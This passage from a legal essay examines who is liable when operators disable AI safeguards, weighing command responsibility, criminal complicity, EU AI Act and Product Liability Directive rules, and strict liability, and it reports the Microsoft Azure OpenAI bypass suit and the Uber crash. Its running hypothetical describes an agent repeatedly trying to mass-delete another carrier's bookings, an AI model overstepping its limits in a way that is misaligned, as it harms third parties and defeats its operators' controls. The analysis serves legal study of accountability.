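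In this case, the agent's goal is weak evidence about the manager, who only wanted delivery slots. The filter's record of blocked deletions is much better evidence because it shows what the manager could have foreseen. The record does not show whether the manager read it, which would still matter for a charge of recklessness.

### What a prosecutor would gain

If a legislature extended superior responsibility to AI systems and to serious damage to other people's data, the new rule would change little about fault in a civil case, because the carrier can already sue the firm for negligence. It would mainly allow criminal convictions on a fault standard close to negligence, where prosecutors would normally have to prove recklessness.

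Treating the AI system as a subordinate would also cover people who did not remove any safeguards. A night supervisor might take over the agent an hour before the deletion, see that the filter is off and leave it off. Criminal law would not usually punish that omission, but a commander has a duty to act from the moment of taking control. Buchan and Tsagourias would also require a new commander to deal with crimes committed under a predecessor, but international courts have so far refused to do this.

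The duty to repress would also apply the next morning. A manager who learned of the deletion and neither investigated it nor restored the filter could be guilty even if the agent never deleted anything again. A negligence claim over that later inaction would fail without further damage.

Treating the AI system as a subordinate could also make causation easier to prove. A negligence claim over removing the approval step could fail because the dispatcher might have approved the deletion without reading it. Buchan and Tsagourias treat a superior's failure to use an existing power to prevent a crime as a sufficient causal link. That standard is generous to the prosecution, and is easier to justify if the offence is only neglect of duty.

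### Whether everyone who shapes a system commands it

Scharf and Bazzy extend command beyond military commanders to developers, procurement officers and operators, calling each a "de facto commander" of a different layer of the system. They reason that a system like Lavender filters possible targets before any officer sees them, so whoever sets its thresholds and chooses its training data has already made part of the decision. On that reasoning, the logistics firm's agent would have at least four commanders: the developer, the manager, the engineer and whoever bought it.

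This is the weakest step in the argument. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Čelebići case that influence does not amount to effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that AI can be a subordinate but count far fewer people as its commanders. Programmers within the chain of command do not normally decide when to launch a weapon, what it should attack or when to withdraw it, so they are very unlikely to have effective control. An outside programmer might share command with a military officer in very exceptional circumstances. Manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve a weapon for use are not its commanders, although other laws may apply to them. On this view, the only commander at the logistics firm would be the manager, who decided how the agent ran and could have ordered the engineer to restore the filter.

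Scharf and Bazzy answer that "responsibility must follow influence", especially where human review has become a formality. This assumes the point the tribunal rejected, though it may be fair as a moral principle. Their alternative, accessory liability, is more promising because it does not require command. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for knowingly contributing to a group's attack on a village. By analogy, they would convict people who knew or should have known that they had "enabled a system that bypassed safeguards" required by the law of war.

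An engineer who disables a filter could fit that description. But Katanga was aware that the crimes were likely, which is more than "should have known". The provision used against him also concerns groups with a common criminal purpose, which a firm trying to clear a backlog of deliveries does not have.

A narrower solution is to decide who the commander is before anything goes wrong. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal controls on AI, Australian defence policy lets an "Accountable Officer" choose how humans will control a system, for example by approving its actions. A law for commercial operators could require each firm to appoint a similar officer, who would have to consent before anyone removed a safeguard.

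However, a title does not give anyone the power to prevent harm. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI system's target recommendation and must take responsibility for it without being able to audit it fully. An officer appointed by the logistics firm would be in a similar position if they lacked the authority to overrule the operations manager during a busy week.

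## The case for treating AI as a tool and charging the people who used it

Other lawyers would treat the logistics firm's agent as equipment, like a lorry with its brakes disconnected, and ask what the manager and the engineer did with it. They think it is a mistake to look for an AI system's commander, and would apply superior responsibility only between people.

### Why a machine cannot be the guilty subordinate

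Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that a superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to. A machine can perform the criminal act but cannot form *mens rea*, so it commits no crime for which its superior could be responsible. Coco agrees, and adds that punishment is meaningless for a system that cannot suffer or feel guilt.

Buchan and Tsagourias had answered this objection with the example of a severely impaired soldier who kills someone, arguing that the commander should still be liable for failing to stop the killing. They distinguish a justification, such as self-defence, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, such as mental incapacity, which leaves the act unlawful but the person blameless. An AI system, they argue, is like the excused soldier. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind.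 Rarity alone seems a weak reason to treat the two differently. A better one is that an excused soldier may still have meant to kill, so a prosecutor can sometimes prove intent, which is impossible with software.

Spadaro also denies that anyone has effective control over a machine in the doctrine's sense. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict where and when it operates, but armies do this with every weapon they own. The trial judges in *Bemba* listed signs of effective control, such as the power to promote, remove and discipline members of the force, and several make sense only for people. A superior must also be able to punish subordinates or refer them to the authorities, and no prosecutor can charge a program. Spadaro thinks reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves none of the purposes of punishment. This goes slightly too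 far, because deactivating a dangerous system incapacitates it, and incapacitation is one of the purposes she lists.

Scharf and Bazzy, who want courts to recognise "digital subordinates", concede that Article 28 of the Rome Statute is centred on human beings, which could leave nobody liable for what an autonomous weapon does. They cite Acquaviva's *Crimes without Humanity?* (2023) for this point. Acquaviva considers whether requiring "meaningful human control" would help, but finds the phrase hard to define or apply consistently. He also warns that causation is harder to prove with systems such as drone swarms, in which many machines coordinate without central direction. He concludes that the law needs new frameworks.

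Spadaro doubts that changing superior responsibility is necessary or useful. She argues that if the doctrine applied where no human subordinate had committed a crime, courts would convict whoever was nominally in control on a standard of criminal negligence. She would rather require that a person keep enough control over the system to be directly responsible for what it does.

### Crimes with AI and crimes by AI

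Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI from crimes committed *by* AI. Someone who uses an AI system to commit a crime is responsible in the same way as someone who uses a gun. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system acts autonomously and unpredictably, and no person's wrongful act explains the result. Some scholars call these cases "hard AI crimes", and a few would consider punishing the AI system itself. Coco sides with the majority, who would hold the people behind the system responsible.

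The logistics firm's case falls between the two. Nobody used the agent to delete another carrier's bookings, but its attempt was predictable because the filter had blocked three earlier attempts in a month. Removing a safeguard often moves a case closer to the first category because a person has deliberately changed what the system can do, but that alone does not make the person guilty of a crime.

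### Charging people directly

International criminal law has several ways to charge people who take part in a crime, and most national systems have similar ones. This table follows Coco's account of the state of mind each requires.

| Charge | What the defendant did | State of mind required | Is recklessness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perpetration | Carried out the crime, with the AI system as a tool | Intent, or awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events | Not normally at the ICC; the ICTY accepted it for attacks on civilians |
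| Joint perpetration | Made an essential contribution to a shared plan | Whatever the crime itself requires, plus awareness that the plan will result in the crime | Not normally at the ICC |
| Instigation | Ordered or persuaded someone else to commit the crime | Intent to do the prompting, knowing that it will influence the other person | Sometimes, where the law accepts awareness that a crime is substantially likely |
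| Aiding and abetting | Gave help that had a substantial effect on the crime | At the ICC, the purpose of facilitating the crime; under customary law, knowledge of assisting it | No |

In one of Coco's examples, a general wants to use a targeting system that has mistaken civilians for fighters. A data analyst hides the false positives, a software engineer overrides the safeguards, and the general authorises a strike that kills many civilians. If they acted intentionally under a common plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime, and each contribution was essential, all three are perpetrators, and the engineer is not merely a helper even though the general ordered the strike.

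Some scholars would say that the general committed the crime "through another person", with the AI system as an innocent agent. Coco objects that the system is an instrument, not a person, though he notes that the user is a perpetrator either way. The idea fits the engineer at the logistics firm better. Suppose the manager wanted to damage the other carrier, hid the report on blocked deletions, and told an unsuspecting engineer to switch off the filter. The engineer would then be an innocent agent in the ordinary sense, and the manager would be the perpetrator.

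People can also commit a crime by omission if they have a legal duty to stop a system and deliberately let it run. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo link this form of liability to the human ability to supervise, intervene in and halt an attack. An off switch therefore helps prosecutors as well as protecting potential victims, because without one nobody may have been able to stop the system.

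Recklessness is often the most a prosecutor can prove against someone who removed a safeguard, and at the ICC it is usually not enough. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. According to Spadaro, the Court's appeal judges have interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty about future events. Coco credits Acquaviva with an example that might meet this standard, in which someone deploys a system in an environment it was not trained for and it predictably fails.

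The logistics firm's figures illustrate the difference between recklessness and virtual certainty. The agent attempted about 0.75 mass deletions a week. If the attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *t* weeks is 1 − *e*^(−0.75*t*). That is about 10% in one night, 53% in a week and 95% in four weeks. A manager who knew the record and turned the filter off for one night took a serious risk, but was far from certain that the agent would attempt a deletion that night. If the manager left it off for several months, it would be much easier to argue that they knew the agent would attempt another.

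The outcome can therefore depend on which law applies. Coco describes a general who ignores earlier misidentifications, deploys an autonomous weapon in a city and kills children in a school. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the ICTY accept recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty by that standard, but a prosecutor at the ICC would normally have to prove more than recklessness. National law is often less demanding. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness is enough when an offence does not name a state of mind. A commercial operator who knowingly took a serious risk may be easier to convict under national law than a general would be at the ICC.

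The manager who never saw the report is harder to prosecute. Negligence is generally not enough for war crimes, and Coco mentions lowering the standard to negligence, or dropping the fault requirement altogether, as possible ways to close the gap. He also notes that knowledge is hard to prove because AI systems are complex. It may be fairer to ask what users knew about a system's likely effects in the setting where they used it than to expect them to understand in detail how it works.

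Instigation and aiding also require somebody else to commit a crime, or at least attempt one in the case of instigation. If an autonomous system did everything and no human had a guilty mind, there is no crime to assist. This protects many people who strip open-weight models and publish them for strangers. Their help may be substantial, and it can count even if it came long before the crime and from another country. But someone who uploads a model usually does not know of any particular crime, let alone intend to facilitate it. A supplier who maintains a system for a known client is more exposed. Coco argues that such a supplier may be liable for contributing to a group's crime if they know that the client, acting as part of a group with a common purpose, plans to use the system for crime.

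### The manager of the person who removed the safeguard

Both Spadaro and Coco accept that superior responsibility applies when a human subordinate commits a crime by misusing an AI system. If an engineer does this, the prosecutor can treat the engineer as the subordinate and the manager as the superior, and does not have to treat the software as a subordinate. Only the engineer needs to have committed the underlying crime.

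The logistics firm's case would need a domestic statute, because deleting bookings is not an international crime. Suppose a legislature has made superiors liable for ordinary offences their employees commit with AI systems, and that recklessly damaging another company's data is also a crime.

The original facts are not the best test of such a statute, because the manager ordered the removal, and a direct charge such as instigation would take precedence. So suppose instead that the engineer, tired of complaints about delays, switches off the filter one morning without asking anyone. The manager finds out at noon and does nothing, and the agent deletes the bookings that night. Whether the manager is liable as a superior depends on what the engineer was thinking:

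| The engineer's state of mind | The engineer's crime | The manager's liability as a superior |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the filter was redundant and had never seen what it blocked | None | None |
| Knew about the three blocked deletions and took the chance | Reckless damage | Liable if the manager had the knowledge that the statute requires |
| Wanted to damage the other carrier | Intentional damage | Liable on the same condition |

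In the second and third situations, the other elements are fairly easy to prove. The manager could give the engineer orders, and restoring the filter was a specific measure that would have taken minutes. Knowledge is harder to prove because the manager must have known, or had the required warning, that the engineer was committing a crime. Knowing that the filter was off might not be enough if the manager had no idea what it had been blocking.

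In the first situation, the manager escapes this charge even if they had read the report and knew how dangerous the removal was. This gives firms an incentive to keep their engineers ignorant, since doing so could protect their managers. Direct liability would address part of this problem, because a manager who knows the danger and has a legal duty to control it could be guilty by omission. But national laws differ on when such a duty exists, and the new statute would not have created one.

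Spadaro describes a similar gap in war. The first time an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, its operator may have had no reason to expect it. In that case the operator is not guilty of a war crime, and therefore neither is the operator's superior. After that, both have notice of the danger, and the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until someone fixes it. A working safeguard can give that notice before anyone is harmed, as the logistics firm's filter did when it blocked the first three deletions.

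Spadaro also uses the doctrine to work out what supervisors should do before anything goes wrong. Much of her list matches the commander's duties that Buchan and Tsagourias describe, but she adds that supervisors should make sure operators understand how a system works, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. At the logistics firm, that would include telling the engineer what the filter had been blocking.

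A human subordinate also makes the duty to punish workable, because the manager can discipline the engineer or report the matter to the police.

The firm may be easier to charge than the manager. American law, as Spadaro notes, can hold a corporation criminally liable for what its agents do within the scope of their authority and for its benefit, while German criminal law does not hold legal entities responsible. Even in the United States, though, a prosecutor normally has to find a crime by an employee. Coco calls the wider difficulty the "problem of many hands". If one engineer loosened a setting, another later changed a default and a third deployed the result, each may have known too little to be guilty, which would leave no subordinate's crime for which to charge a superior.

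### Who gets blamed in practice

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) review psychological research on whom people blame when a machine does something terrible, to see whether holding commanders liable for AI systems would work in practice. In one experiment they discuss, Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about a war crime committed by either an autonomous weapon or a human pilot. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible for sending the autonomous weapon. But participants still blamed that commander less than they blamed the pilot in the human version, and many were also willing to blame the weapon.

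People who give orders may feel less responsible too. In a 2018 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who gave painful electric shocks on the commander's orders, and a victim. The researchers measured each person's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. Commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered a shock than when they gave it themselves, and agents had a weaker one when they obeyed than when they chose freely.

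Oimann and Salatino do not think this rules out command responsibility for AI systems, because courts convict people for what they did and knew, not for how responsible they felt. They are more worried that superiors will use a machine as a scapegoat and delegate more to it because it shields them. This seems a good practical reason to call an AI system a tool. Calling it a subordinate invites the defence to talk about the machine's misconduct, when the purpose of the doctrine is to convict the superior.

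Microsoft blamed people rather than the model when somebody bypassed its AI safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the company sued ten individuals in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024, accusing them of using stolen credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that the group altered what the service would do and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

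Microsoft's claims included computer intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and violations of copyright, trademark and racketeering law. None of these laws was written for AI safeguards, though the Digital Millennium Copyright Act comes close because it bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. An early court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which disrupted the service but did not establish that anyone was liable. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its accusations were still unproven when Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) summarised the case that March.

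The suit suggests that a company whose service is misused will pursue outsiders who break in, particularly those who build tools for others. The company had the money and the technical records to sue. The people in the images were not plaintiffs. The case is also a poor guide to an ordinary operator's liability, because the logistics firm stole no credentials and changed settings on a system it was paying to use.

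Uber had disabled a safeguard on the self-driving test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had automatic emergency braking, which Uber's set-up disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, partly to stop the two systems interfering with each other. Uber had also limited its own software's ability to brake hard, because false alarms could make the car behave erratically. The company relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene.

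The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in most variations of the scenario and slowed the car considerably in the rest.

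In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was the easiest person to charge. Her job behind the wheel was to watch the road, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down. The decision to disable Volvo's braking involved more people and had an engineering reason, and Uber could say it had replaced the safeguard with a human driver. This would have made recklessness much harder to prove against any one engineer, though it does not make the decision reasonable, since people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the driving.

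A statute on superior responsibility might have exposed Vasquez's managers to criminal liability, because her offense could have served as the underlying crime. The safety board found that Uber's managers could review drivers' behavior after a trip but rarely did. If the footage would have shown that drivers often used their phones, those managers might have been liable under a "should have known" test, but probably not under a test of conscious disregard. Neither test would necessarily have covered the people who disabled the emergency braking, unless they also supervised Vasquez or one of them had committed a crime of their own.

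## The case for treating whoever modifies a system as its maker

Criminal law offered no easy way to hold the people at Uber who disabled Volvo's emergency braking responsible. But under product-safety law, a company that alters a finished product enough to make it more dangerous takes over the manufacturer's duties. It must assess and document the altered product's risks and, under some laws, pay for the harm that follows. Applied to AI, this rule would make an operator who removes an important safeguard the legal maker of the modified system.

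The argument for the rule is that the developer assessed the system with its safeguards on. Once an operator switches them off, nobody has assessed the system that is running, and the operator is usually in the best position to do it. The rule should also be easier to enforce than superior responsibility. A regulator has to show that the operator made the change, that the change was large enough, and that the operator then failed to do what a maker must do, but not that a manager opened a report. Deciding which changes are large enough is harder. European law has several tests for this, and the logistics firm's change would probably not meet any of them.

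### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, calls the maker of an AI system its provider and a business that uses one its deployer. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is, or helps to keep safe, a product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device. The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

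Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider and takes over these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg think an HR department would meet the last condition by using ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants, even if a person checked the results.

An operator who removes a safeguard is more likely to become a provider through substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through the definition. For an operator to become the provider in this way, the facts must meet these conditions:

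1. The system is high-risk and is already on the market or in use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
3. The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The new provider then needs a new conformity assessment, though it does not have to repeat tests on anything the change left alone.

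CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Its HR department uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched the code, and CERRE leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. Removing a safeguard could be a clearer case. Suppose the system holds every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, and the retailer switches that step off. The Act requires human oversight, so the change very probably affects compliance, and the retailer becomes the provider unless the vendor had planned for the change. CERRE wants official guidance to list changes to filters, guardrails, safety thresholds and human oversight among those that can affect compliance.

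The exception for planned changes gives vendors a good deal of influence over who is responsible. CERRE observes that a vendor can choose how broadly to define its initial assessment, and a broad one leaves customers with less to reassess. If the vendor documents the off switch as a planned option, the vendor remains the provider when a customer uses the switch. But it would have to show that the system still meets the requirements after the switch is used, which would be difficult if the switch disables the only human check.

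An operator could also weaken a safeguard in steps that are each too small to count as a substantial modification, for instance by loosening a filter slightly every month. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to one, though it acknowledges that this would add to the cost of compliance.

When the duties transfer, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider with documents, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider could continue to take responsibility for a system that is legally no longer its own.

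None of this affects the logistics firm, because booking lorries is not on the high-risk list. The firm could switch off every safeguard the agent has and remain a deployer. This could change if the agent began, on its own, to assign jobs to drivers according to their past behavior. That use is on the list, even though nobody at the firm chose it. CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that a person decided what the system was for.

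### What the 2026 delay changes

Article 25 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The rules, including Article 25, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

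The delay lasts longer for systems already in use. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Suppose the retailer bought its ranking system in 2026. If it switches off the recruiter's confirmation in November 2027, no duties transfer. If it waits until January 2028, the result depends on whether changing a setting is a significant change in design. A regulator could argue that a human check is a central part of the design, while the retailer could reply that the design always included the switch. If the retailer is right, the system remains exempt and no duties transfer under Article 25.

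The same regulation added a ban that covers the removal of safeguards more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to use an AI system for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation's preamble confirms that the ban applies to deployers who circumvent preventive measures to make such material. But the ban on use does not cover accidents, so a regulator has to prove the deployer's purpose, which transferring the maker's duties was supposed to make unnecessary.

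### One third of the original training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. All providers must meet copyright duties, and most must also document their models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. But the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not settle who must comply when another company modifies the model.

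The European Commission (2025) tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and even then the new provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

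The arithmetic shows how high the line is. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, and suppose that training it took 10^25 operations. Above that amount, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The line for a modifier is

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, therefore takes about

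6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

The operator would need about 8 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, nearly 800,000 times as much text.

A compute threshold measures how much computation a change took, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can alter a model's behavior significantly and unexpectedly. Switching off a filter or rewriting the model's instructions requires no training, so an operator can do either any number of times without approaching the threshold. Almost everyone who published the stripped models counted by 10a Labs is probably far below it too.

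The guidelines use compute as a rough indicator of capability, and removing safeguards does not necessarily make a model more capable. For the same reason, the European Commission does not let a provider avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail, but it also means that removing them does not change the model's category.

The line also does not affect a developer that loosens its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, notes that the line applies only to other companies, and that the original provider's later training counts as part of the same model's life. The developer remains the provider and keeps its existing duties.

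There is still a reasonable case for the line. Companies can tell in advance, without paying for tests, which side a project will fall on, and thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes can ignore the provider rules. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. A court could therefore hold that someone who stripped a model's safeguards with very little computing had become its provider.

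Hacker and Holweg describe what may happen if no court treats a company that modifies a model as its provider. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The original developer has no duty to assess the result because it did not do the fine-tuning, and the company has no such duty unless it counts as a provider. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems do not apply either, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system. Nobody would have to test the hateful chatbot or reduce its risks.

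### Adding a test of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add another way to become a provider. They considered treating all fine-tuning as a substantial modification unless tests showed that the risks had not changed. That would fit the Act's emphasis on risk, but many smaller companies could not run the tests. Their compromise is a hybrid they call compute and consequence scanning.

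The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A company that modifies a model would do a simple version. If it finds a major new risk, it becomes the provider, however little computing power it used. Altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests would typically qualify. New instructions normally would not, but an instruction to produce hate speech could.

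The table compares the two tests for changes to the same 70-billion-parameter model.

| Change | Training operations | Share of the one-third line | Provider under the compute line? | Provider under the hybrid test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model to produce hate speech | 0 | 0% | No | Probably |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens so that the model stops refusing | 4.2 × 10^18 | 0.00013% | No | Typically yes |
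| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of carefully chosen industrial data | 4.2 × 10^18 | 0.00013% | No | Usually not |
| Training on a further 8 trillion tokens of harmless text | 3.4 × 10^24 | 101% | Yes | Yes, unless there is extensive evidence that the risks have not changed |

The two fine-tuning runs use the same amount of computing, and only the hybrid test distinguishes them. However, companies lose some certainty under that test. The company making the change also does the scan, and has an interest in finding nothing serious. A regulator who disagreed with the result would have to show what a competent scan would have found, which is close to showing what a superior should have known. It is still easier to show, because the regulator can repeat the scan and does not have to prove what any particular manager had read.

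The hybrid test would probably not cover the logistics firm either. Its filter was separate from the model, and Hacker and Holweg say a substantial modification generally involves changing the model's weights. When the fault lies in the surrounding system, they would leave most cases to negligence law and the high-risk rules. They would make the operator a model provider only if the consequences could be catastrophic, and several thousand deleted bookings would not meet that standard.

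CERRE also notes that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification compares a system with the version that passed its conformity assessment, and general-purpose systems usually have not had one. For those systems, a regulator would have no official description of which safeguards were supposed to be in place. CERRE asks the Commission to address this in guidelines that were still in preparation in June 2026. One solution would be to require developers to publish a list of the safeguards they supply and the settings they have tested, so that regulators could compare a stripped system with it.

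### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly governs relations between companies and regulators, and its fines do not compensate injured people. Some national laws allow private claims for breaches of the Act. German law, for example, lets people claim damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect them, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers a more direct route. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions make this easier to prove.

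Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Suppose a company buys an AI system that controls home boilers. The company removes the limit on water temperature to heat houses faster, without the developer's permission, and sells the altered system to households. If the water scalds a child, the family can claim against the company as a manufacturer, even if no one there knew about the danger.

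The company is not liable for defects in parts of the product that its modification did not affect, but the modification restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire. If the developer authorised the change, the change counts as within the developer's control, and the developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

The Directive has two definitions of a substantial modification. If product-safety law already sets a threshold for that type of product, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should supply the threshold for AI, so that anyone who becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under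 the Directive. This would be simple, but the Act's definition depends on conformity assessments that the Act does not yet require. Until it does, courts have good reason to use the Directive's own definition, which suits the removal of safeguards well because risk is one of its criteria.

The choice matters most for general-purpose models. If courts applied the one-third threshold under the Directive, a business that used 4.2 × 10^18 operations to strip a model's safeguards and then sold the result would not be a manufacturer. Courts are not required to do so, because the European Commission says its guidelines apply only to the AI Act. Under the Directive's own definition, the same business could well be liable. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped model for free would usually not be liable, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

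The other carrier could not use the Directive against the logistics firm. The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not the loss of a company's booking records. The firm also never supplied the altered agent to anyone else. And if the developer's terms allowed customers to switch off the filter, the firm could argue that the change was within the developer's control.

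### California and the AI LEAD Act

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a defendant might have claimed that the system's independent action broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The law does not transfer the maker's duties to anyone.

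If the case arose in California, neither the logistics firm nor the engineer, who modified the system by switching off the filter, could use the defence that the agent had decided to delete the bookings. Both could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame, because the law leaves other defences in place. The carrier would also have to prove negligence in the usual way, and the three blocked deletions would help it do so with or without the new law. The law mainly prevents defendants from turning the trial into an argument about how independent the machine was.

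The AI LEAD Act is closer to the European approach. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to create a federal product-liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. The bill mainly covers developers, but it would also hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer caused harm by substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. The bill has not passed and will expire if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

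The bill would cover financial losses as well as physical injuries, so the carrier would have less trouble claiming for its idle lorries than under the European Directive. It would still have to persuade a court that switching off two safeguards was a substantial modification. The firm would answer that it had only used settings the developer supplied, and that using them did not make the agent a different product. The carrier's best reply is that only the filter had stopped the agent's earlier attempts, so the agent that ran that night was, in practice, a different and much more dangerous product.

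## The case for liability that does not depend on what the operator knew

If the law made the logistics firm pay for whatever its agent did, the carrier could avoid arguing about whether the agent was a different product. Nobody would have to establish whether the manager had opened the report on blocked deletions, a fact that affects the outcome under most rules of criminal liability. Other rules go further and convict senior people because of the position they held, or punish the removal of a safeguard even if it harms nobody. All these rules make the operator's knowledge matter less, though it still tends to matter for defences or sentencing.

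### Strict liability for the damage

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, puts developing the most advanced AI in the same legal class as keeping wild animals. In many jurisdictions, a tiger's owner is liable for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Developers would likewise pay for all the damage their agents did (Slabe 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). Porcaro, who starts from the rule on blasting, would also let a claimant collect the full sum from either the company that hosts a model or the customer that uses it. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work through the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires.

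Strict liability helps an injured person most when nobody was careless, or when carelessness is too hard to prove. An operator who switches off a filter resembles someone who opens a tiger's cage. Opening the cage is careless by any standard, so the person injured hardly needs strict liability.

Strict liability may also be unavailable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The logistics firm's agent would probably fail the first condition for two reasons. A cheap filter had stopped all three attempted mass deletions, so reasonable care removed most of the danger, and lost bookings are not physical harm. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine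 has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data, but thinks courts could extend it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more doubtful. He told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

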